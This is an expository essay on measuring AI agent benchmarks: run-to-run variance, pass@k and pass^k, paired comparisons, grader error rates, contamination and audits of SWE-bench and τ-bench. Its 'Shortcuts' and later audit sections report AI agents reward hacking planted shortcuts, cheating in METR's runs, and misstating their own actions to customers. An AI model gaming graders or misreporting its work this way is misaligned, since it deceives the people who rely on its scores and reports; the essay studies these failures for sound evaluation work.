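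Running each of the 500 tasks ten times instead of once reduces the standard error of the expected score on those tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5. For new tasks of the same kind, the standard error falls only from 2.1 points to 1.6, and no number of runs would bring it below 1.5. The extra 4,500 runs narrow the 95% interval for new tasks from ±4.2 points to ±3.1.

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7 points. Wang recommends calculating the variance separately for each task and averaging the results, which gives a much more precise estimate from the same runs. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs each, the estimate based on whole-benchmark scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-task estimate.

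BC-Bench, the benchmark of repairs to Microsoft's business software, is a fairly careful example of current reporting. Sun and Hansen ran each agent through the full set of tasks five times and published a 95% interval with each mean. GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 65.1%, with an interval of 62.6% to 67.6%. They explain that the intervals cover only run-to-run variation on a fixed list of tasks.

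The 95% interval for new tasks is much wider, at about ±7 to ±9 points instead of ±2.5. The agent solved 51 of the 101 tasks every time and failed 176 of its 250 runs on the other 50, and the exact width depends on how those failures were spread across the 50 tasks. The narrower interval is correct for the same 101 tasks, but a company that wants to know how the agent would do on its own bugs needs the wider one. It should probably allow for even more uncertainty, since all the tasks come from two Microsoft repositories and the company's code may be quite different.

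### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Repeated runs can also show how an agent would do if it had several attempts at each task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of its m runs on a task. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k of the runs, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(m − c, k) of those choices contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. For each task, the estimates are therefore

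pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

Five runs with 3 successes contain ten pairs of runs. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9, and three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. The simpler calculation from the observed success rate of 0.6 gives biased estimates, 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and 0.6² = 0.36, because the square of a noisy estimate is too high on average. The bias can be considerable with only five runs. Counting subsets avoids it because any k independent runs are a fair sample of what k runs can do, but this method requires at least k runs.

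The average score does not determine either quantity. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five runs and only 0.5% of them all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The figures differ because the agent has almost no chance of solving many of the tasks, while some are easy for it.

| Agent | One run | At least one of five | All five |
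|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, elaborate scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, minimal scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

pass@k suits work where someone can recognize a good result cheaply, like the programmer with thorough tests. With five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview gains 18.5 points and Devstral-2 gains 12.7, although DeepSWE-preview still solves fewer tasks in five attempts than Devstral-2 does in one. Without a way to tell good patches from bad ones, the programmer would have to pick one of the five at random and would be back at the single-run success rate.

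pass^k suits work without supervision, where a user asks once and expects the result to be right. Sun and Hansen report it for this reason and leave out pass@k, because engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether it eventually succeeds. The choice can change a comparison. In their results, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Copilot with GPT-5.2-Codex both solved 49.5% of the repairs in all five runs, although their average success rates were 68.5% and 60.8%. The two agents ran on slightly different versions of the benchmark, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

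Pass^k describes k attempts at the same task, so it doesn't give the chance that an agent gets through a day of different tasks without a failure. If five customers bring five different tasks, drawn at random, the chance that all five succeed is J⁵. That's about 10% for Devstral-2, far below its pass^5 of 49.1%.

We can also use the table to check the earlier DeepSWE calculation. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5, here 37.4%, is the chance that five runs of a task include both successes and failures. For a task with success probability p, this chance is 5v(1 − v), where v = p(1 − p) is the within-task variance. For this chance to average 37.4% across tasks, the average of v must lie between 0.081 and 0.100. The average within-task variance is therefore nearer 0.09 than 0.11, and the standard error for new tasks after ten runs is about 1.7 points instead of 1.6, which hardly changes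 the conclusion.

### Measuring consistency

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the split between the two variances directly. Their measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = Var(pᵢ) / (Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]).

An ICC of 1 means that each task has the same result on every run, so all the variation comes from differences between tasks, while an ICC near 0 means that nearly all the variation comes from luck within tasks. DeepSWE-preview's ICC is about 0.5 by the calculation above.

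On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search succeeded in 6.6% of runs and had an ICC of 0.30. GPT-5 with web search succeeded in 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more capable and more consistent, and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too.

That advice seems wrong. By their own figures, the within-task variance rose from about 0.04 for GPT-4o to 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o's results varied little because it failed nearly every question nearly every time. The ICC rose because the between-task variance grew even more, from 0.02 to 0.16, as some questions became easy for GPT-5 while others stayed hard. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining information from several documents, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o (77.3% versus 63.5%) but had a lower ICC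 (0.50 versus 0.74). Judging whether that 14-point gain is real requires the standard error of the difference, which the ICC doesn't provide.

The study also suggests that the ICC needs 8 to 16 runs per question to stabilize, or about 32 on the hardest level. Much of the drift comes from how the study calculates the between-task variance. It uses the variance of the observed task averages, which includes chance variation equal to the within-task variance divided by m. For GPT-5 on the hardest level, this chance variation alone would raise the ICC to 0.69 with two runs and 0.66 with four, close to the reported 0.686 and 0.658. Subtracting it removes the bias without more runs, though estimates from two runs would still be noisy.

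*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency independently of how varied the tasks are. It averages (2pᵢ − 1)² over tasks, where pᵢ is the observed success rate on task i. This equals one minus four times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A task that the agent always or never solves counts as 1, and one it solves half the time counts as 0. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is only useful alongside a success rate. The paper's overall reliability score, which also covers properties such as tolerance of faulty tools, improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months.

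### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, it is best to compare their scores task by task. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores.

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 500 tasks once. Both solve 175 of them and both fail 200. A alone solves 75 and B alone solves 50, so A scores 50% and B scores 45%. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 3.2 points and the 95% interval would run from −1.2 to 11.2, which would be weak evidence that A is better.

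The paired calculation gives each task a difference of 1, 0 or −1 and finds the standard error of the average difference, which is 2.2 points. The interval then runs from 0.6 to 9.4, so the same data are now fairly clear evidence that A is better. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the 125 tasks on which the agents differ and reaches a similar conclusion. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of those tasks, and a split at least this uneven (75 to 50) would happen only about 3% of the time.

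The example is typical. Wang compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so it can be estimated from a published leaderboard. Averaging several runs reduces the error further, because pairing cancels only the difficulty that the agents share and leaves each agent's random variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a difference between two typical models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

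With several runs per task, Sun and Hansen use a permutation test. For each task, they subtract one agent's number of successes in five runs from the other's. If neither agent had an advantage, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. They therefore add up the differences under every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

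Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points in Copilot, with a p-value of 0.026. Claude Code beat Copilot by 3.4 points when both ran Claude Opus 4.6, with a p-value of 0.075. Sun and Hansen suggest that the model matters more than the choice between these two scaffolds. Their other two comparisons are consistent with this, with a difference of 7.1 points between models and 1.0 between scaffolds. But a p-value of 0.075 doesn't show that the scaffold has no effect, and a 3.4-point gain could matter to someone choosing between the two products.

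### Related tasks

All these standard errors for new tasks assume that the designers chose each task independently. Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several bugs from one project. An agent that works well with that project's code will tend to solve most of them, so the tenth bug provides less information than the first.

To account for related tasks, Miller uses a clustered standard error. Its square is the square of the ordinary standard error plus, for every pair of tasks in the same group, the product of the two scores' differences from the mean, divided by N². If related tasks tend to score above or below the mean together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In another test, with three or four questions per passage,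 it was only 10% larger.

Suppose 500 tasks come in 50 groups of ten, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent tasks, so the benchmark is about as informative as one with 180 independent tasks. If the tasks come from only twelve projects, as in SWE-bench, even the clustered formula is unreliable, because twelve projects are a small sample of all software.

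Relatedness among tasks affects how well a list represents other tasks, but it doesn't affect how precisely we know the expected score on a fixed list, because chance variation is usually independent from run to run. An exception would be a slow server that spoils many runs on the same afternoon.

### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if the agents are equal. On a fixed list of tasks, each agent then needs about

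2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

complete passes, where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With the median σ of 1.5 points from Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. One pass is enough for a 10-point difference.

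This answers the question only for the tasks on the list. The table below shows the smallest detectable difference between two agents that resemble DeepSWE-preview, each with within-task and between-task variances of 0.11. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between their per-task success probabilities, an invented but plausible figure.

| Runs per task for each agent | Same 500 tasks | New tasks of the same kind |
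|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 3.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |

The first few extra runs are worth having in both cases. After about ten, more runs mostly make the measurement of these 500 tasks more precise and add little information about other tasks. Extra runs also can't remove systematic errors, such as a grader that rejects correct work every time.

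Spreading a fixed total number of runs over more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the expected score. If B is the total, the variance of the estimate is Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/B, and only the first term depends on how the runs are divided. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each. But new tasks are expensive to write, while another run takes only computing time, so the advice mainly applies to people who run only part of a large benchmark to save money.

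The share of tasks needed varies a lot between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to see when part of a benchmark gives the same verdict on two agents as the whole. The criteria allowed at most 5% errors in each direction and at most a quarter of comparisons left undecided, and every group of tasks had to be represented. AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps through code, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. The analysis counted a lead of a single task as a verdict, so some of the full-benchmark verdicts were probably luck. A larger minimum lead is more sensible for most decisions.

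A team with a single task of its own can't add tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this situation with a task in which agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score is the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scores 0.715. They ran six pairings of an agent program and a model 52 times each. The standard deviation between runs of one pairing was typically 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

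With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings that used the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two agent programs apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. But keeping the best of three runs, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules on data, raised the median result by 0.0081, almost as much as the difference between the worst pairing and the best. Such a team is probably better off running the agent it already has three times than spending the money to find out which agent is best.

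## Audits: when a recorded success is not a real one

More runs can't remove a grader's systematic errors, so auditors have to examine the tasks, the graders and the runs to find them. Researchers have done this for many of the best-known agent benchmarks and found serious faults in most of them.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a benchmark should meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. If a shop's refund tool is broken, a refund task fails this condition because even a very able agent can't solve it. Outcome validity means that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. A grader that accepts a refund to the wrong card fails this condition.

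Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist, drawing on known faults and on 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won academic awards. They applied it to ten of the most popular, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied. They also ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

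In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that only sends empty replies passes. Such an agent scored 38%, while an agent running GPT-4o scored 35%. The problem is much smaller in the shop tasks, where Zhu and colleagues put the share of such tasks at 6% and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* counts 5 of 115. An agent that gives in to the customer still fails the airline tasks with forbidden requests, but a pass doesn't show whether the agent knows the ticket rules or just did nothing.

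In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and a grader compares their output with that of a reference program on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout, so programs that would fail on other shapes passed. The benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld's browser section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed since the designers wrote the checks. This lowered the best open-source agent's score on that section by 28 points.

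### What grading errors do to a score

Let p be the share of runs that really complete the task. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of bad results that the grader accepts, and b the false-failure rate, the share of good results that it rejects. The benchmark then reports, on average,

observed rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose a is 10% and b is 5%. An agent that really succeeds 20% of the time scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 27%. An agent that really succeeds 80% of the time scores 78%. The weak agent gains a lot from false passes because it fails often, while the strong agent loses slightly more to false failures than it gains from false passes. The real gap of 60 points shrinks to 51 in the recorded scores.

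In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.85 here. The better agent still has the higher expected score as long as both agents have the same a and b, and these add up to less than 1. But with the same amount of noise, detecting the smaller gap takes about 1/0.85², or 1.4, times as many runs.

However, two agents can have different error rates on the same benchmark. One agent's wrong repairs may be near misses that pass the tests, while another's crash immediately. Suppose agent A really succeeds 60% of the time and agent B 55%, and b, the share of real successes recorded as failures, is 5% for both. If a, the share of real failures recorded as successes, is 5% for A but 20% for B, A scores 59% and B scores 61%, so the worse agent leads. In the extreme case, the do-nothing agent never does the work, so p is 0 and its entire score of 38% consists of false passes. An agent that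 tries to help will sometimes make a forbidden change and lose points that the do-nothing agent gets.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took solutions to short programming problems that had passed the standard tests and tested them much more thoroughly. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that turned out to be wrong. This doesn't quite show that false-pass rates differ between models, because weaker models would have a larger share of false passes even if the false-pass rate, a, were the same for every model. In the example above, a is 10% for both agents, but 30% of the weak agent's passes are false, compared with only 3% of the strong agent's.

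The finding still matters to anyone who reruns an agent until the tests pass, because further attempts find more passing solutions but don't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. If 30% of a weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, it can't match a model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt, however many times it retries.

Real leaderboards change when someone improves the grader. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wrote stronger tests for half of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and regraded the patches of the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The second-place agent's score fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and it took the lead.

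If the new tests are right about every patch, the old leader produced 189 wrong patches and 83 of them passed the old tests, a false-pass rate of 44%. The new leader's rate was 60 out of 173, or 35%. Both are far above the 10% in the example. The difference between them is less than two standard errors, so it could be luck. The top agent in a list of 30 has probably also had more than its share of false passes, so some of the old leader's fall was to be expected. Even a much milder correction can affect rankings. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 wrongly accepted patches on the same benchmark, and correcting them changed 11 of 45 positions.

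*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, reports that grading errors hardly affect its rankings. Its designers estimated their grader's error rates from human judgements and added random errors at those rates in 500 simulations. Six of nine models kept their exact rank every time, and none moved more than two places. But the simulations used the same error rates for every model, which mostly preserves the order. They don't test what happens if the grader is more lenient with one model's mistakes than with another's.

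### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Yu and colleagues looked for false passes, while OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is mainly about false failures on the same benchmark. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified had already been screened in 2024, when OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three engineers per task, and kept 500.

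For the new audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and picked out 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. One test suite, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One human repair had fixed three bugs at once, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

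The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, so it is little evidence of how common such faults are among the rest. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Agents therefore had almost no room left to improve their scores by getting better at repairing software.

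Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the Django project added this parameter in about version 4.1. The bugs and repairs in SWE-bench come from public projects, and developers also train models on public code, so the training data can contain the test questions or their answers. This is called contamination.

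To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or details of the description word for word. GPT-5 could see the repair while it asked, so it could have given away some of the answer, although a judge model checked the worst cases for this. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

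Contamination violates task validity rather than outcome validity, because the remembered repair works and the tests should accept it. Better tests therefore wouldn't help. Contamination also makes overly strict tests more damaging. A model that remembers the repair knows which function name the tests expect, while an equally able model that never saw it has to guess, so more of its correct repairs are rejected. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. That doesn't prove that the rise came from memory, but nobody could rule it out from the scores.

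OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 of them as broken, while engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

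The best model had scored 80.3% on those tasks, so it failed 19.7%. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, although OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination than before. Since "broken" covers faults that raise scores as well as ones that lower them, we can't tell from the 30% figure whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

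### Shortcuts

An agent can also get a high score without accomplishing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the formula, these cases are false passes. They are a particular problem because a more capable agent may be better at finding ways to do this, so the false-pass rate needn't fall as agents improve.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut they could do without. The agent gets a table of data and repeatedly edits a program that makes predictions from it, trying to get the best score on a public test set. Each of the three tasks contains a planted shortcut. In one, the test set covers the same users or devices as the training data, so a program can look them up there instead of learning a general pattern. In another, the test rows are near-copies of training rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no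 legitimate method can be expected to do better than 50%. Prasad and colleagues removed the shortcut from a second test set that the agent never sees, so only real improvements carry over to it.

Seven agents each did 180 runs. In half of these, the instructions warned against shortcuts of this kind. Two judge models then read the record of each run and decided whether the submitted program relied on such a shortcut. The table shows the percentage of runs that they classed as reward hacking.

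| Agent's model | All runs | Runs with at least one logged experiment | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 46.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
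| All | 57.1 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi K2.5 looks much better than the others mainly because it often didn't do the task. It logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. The warning helped GPT-5.4 a lot and the rest little or not at all. The rates also depend heavily on the task. They were 82.5% where users or devices overlapped, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips.

The shortcuts inflated the public scores. On the coin-flip task, the median accuracy of the runs classed as reward hacking was 25 points higher on the public set than on the hidden one, compared with half a point for the other runs. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. But a judge from a third model family classed 59.5% of the runs as reward hacking, close to the original figure.

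Some of this may not have been cheating. Without the warning, the agents were told to optimize the public score, and looking up a returning customer's history is a legitimate way to make predictions if the same customers will come back. Whether it is a shortcut depends on what the user wants the program for, which those agents weren't told. The 54% rate after an explicit warning is therefore better evidence about the agents' behaviour than the 60% rate without one. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading the scores, because the public score overstates performance on new customers in either case.

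### The right result by the wrong procedure

A grader that compares databases misses most of what happens during a run. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench four times per task and had GPT-5 read the transcripts. They counted a success only if the run also met six conditions. The agent had to follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, report data such as prices correctly, have done what it told the customer it had done, respect the customer's stated wishes, and answer their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes failed at least one condition.

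| Tasks and model | Recorded success | Success with all six conditions | Share of successes lost | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 50% |
| Shop, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 47% |
| Shop, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 62% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 26% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 34% |

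The last column is a, calculated from the first two columns of figures assuming the stricter standard is correct. It varies much less between models than the share of successes lost. Mistral loses three quarters of its successes mostly because it rarely completes the whole task correctly, and only partly because the grader accepts its mistakes more often. That difference in grading is still enough to put Mistral ahead of Kimi on the shop tasks, though Kimi is ahead under the stricter standard.

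Cao and colleagues checked all 131 rejected airline successes by hand and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them. A few were artifacts of the benchmark. In some runs, for example, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action, but the run still passed.

The rejected successes may not all deserve a 0. Mistral got refund calculations wrong and invented flight details, which no airline would tolerate. But nearly half of Kimi's violations on the airline tasks were misstatements of the rules, which can be harmless or do serious harm depending on what the customer does with the information. Cao and colleagues treat every violation as equally disqualifying, though they suggest weighting violations by risk as a next step.

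*Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows how much these counts depend on which rules are included. It found 723 violations in runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids but few customers would notice or care about. A finding that 27% to 78% of successes broke the rules is a good reason to read transcripts before trusting an agent with refunds, but it isn't an estimate of how often customers would be harmed.

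### What designers can do

The easiest precaution is to run an agent that does nothing before releasing a benchmark. *MultiVerse* (2026), whose tasks span several online services, ran this check and got 0 passes on 397 tasks. This rules out only the crudest false passes, since an agent that does plausible but wrong work might still pass. When a do-nothing agent scores 38%, subtracting 38 points from each published result doesn't correct it, because agents that act don't automatically get those points. The benchmark's designers have to change the tasks, for instance by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why it can't change a ticket.

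Stronger tests reduce false passes but can add false failures. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the task concerns how Django supplies a password to a database program. The human repair also converts the password to text, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. All 25 passed the original tests, which used only passwords that were already text, but they fail a new test that uses other kinds of input. The defect is real, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so the new test resembles those OpenAI criticized for checking unstated requirements. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent false failures by loosening any test that failed a correct alternative repair, but they mostly used language models to judge which alternatives were correct.

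Language models are still poor at writing graders from scratch. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, whose graders accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. Even a grader with the best of both rates, 70% and 96%, would shrink a real 60-point gap between two models' success rates to about 40 points.

People who build graders by hand also make mistakes, and tend to blame the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that its authors found in their own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they first assumed that the model was at fault. Agreement between models was one useful warning sign. Three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which included a scale factor that wasn't in the task. Models can also share a mistake,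 so such agreement is a reason to check the reference but doesn't prove it wrong.

Separating the agent from the grader prevents a different group of errors. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab on which an agent could score without the ability being tested. For 19 of them, the cause was hidden data or a weakness in the grading process. The paper recommends keeping the grader's files out of the agent's reach, generating new secret test inputs for every run and carrying nothing over between runs. Several agents had solved such tasks without exploiting these flaws, but the next agent might exploit them. Designers need to repeat the audit whenever they change the task files, the grader, the scaffold or the scoring rule. Many benchmarks need such audits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found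 219 design flaws in ten popular benchmarks and showed that an agent could get a nearly perfect score on nine of them without solving a single task.

Separation can't correct a test that checks the wrong thing, and it wouldn't have removed the shortcuts in Prasad and colleagues' data. Removing those shortcuts requires a hidden test set, which also protects against contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to find faults like the ones in SWE-bench.

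That leaves reading the transcripts, which can reveal errors in both directions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, traces seven recorded failures, 4.7% of those it examined, to broken tasks, including some that sent the agent to search engines that no longer worked. If reviewers check a random sample of passes and failures, they can also correct the average:

p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g.

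Here q is the recorded success rate, f is the share of passes that are false, and g is the share of failures that are false. The weak agent from the earlier example had a recorded rate of 27%, with f about 30% and g about 1.4%, and the formula gives its real rate of 20%. The sample has to be random, so the 59.4% from OpenAI's 138 tasks, which were not randomly chosen, can't be used as g.

How many recorded successes are real also depends on what reviewers count as real. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to 84 recorded passes on a benchmark of professional tasks: whether the grader gave the same verdict again, whether the transcript showed the work behind the answer, whether the agent's final report was true, and whether five repeated runs gave consistent results. Only 19 passes (23%) met all four. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark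 of command-line tasks, 42% of 180 passes did. These figures probably understate the share of genuine successes by a lot. Inconsistency was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench, but an agent that solves a task in three of five attempts has still solved it three times. Sediqin and colleagues also rejected any pass whose grader they couldn't rerun.

After reviewers find a false pass, they must decide how to score it. METR (2026) had to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which here means how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it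 left them out.

METR normally counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures. This makes sense for measuring how often the agent will do the work as asked, but it underestimates what the agent could do without cheating. Excluding these runs would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but an agent may cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise solve. In this case, the exclusions left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

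## Open-ended tasks: rubrics, expert comparisons and judge models

Auditors can identify a false pass only if they know what real success looks like. They usually do for a refund or a software repair, even if they argue about the details. Many of the tasks that people would most like to delegate have no such standard. When an agent writes a report or chooses a research project, many results are acceptable and no automatic test can fully assess their quality. Benchmark designers instead score these open-ended tasks with rubrics, expert comparisons or judge models, and the meaning of an average score depends heavily on the method.

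### Why one criterion isn't enough

Suppose the head of a small research group asks an agent what the group should study next year. Dozens of answers might be good, so there is no reference answer to compare with. Somebody has to decide how much originality matters relative to feasibility, and experienced researchers would disagree about that. The best evidence of a proposal's quality is whether the project produces anything worthwhile, but that may take three years to find out, and the group will only find out about the project it picks.

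Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, describe an extreme case. They call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method of finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. They propose grading arguments instead of conclusions, since people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is good.

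Even then, experts may agree on an overall mark but disagree about its parts. Four of the raters marked a critique of approval voting, in which voters can vote for as many candidates as they like. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overall marks ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35, but their marks for how successfully the critique attacked its target ranged from 0.55 to 0.94.

A model that is good at tasks with clear answers may still show poor judgement on open-ended ones. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. A test that supplied the measure of success would not have revealed the first weakness.

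### A tree of small requirements

One approach is to break a large judgement into many small ones. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an agent is given one of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and has to reproduce its results. The agent must write its own code, without using the original authors' code, and submit a script that runs all the experiments. The benchmark runs this script on a fresh machine, which helps distinguish reproduced results from numbers the agent merely typed in.

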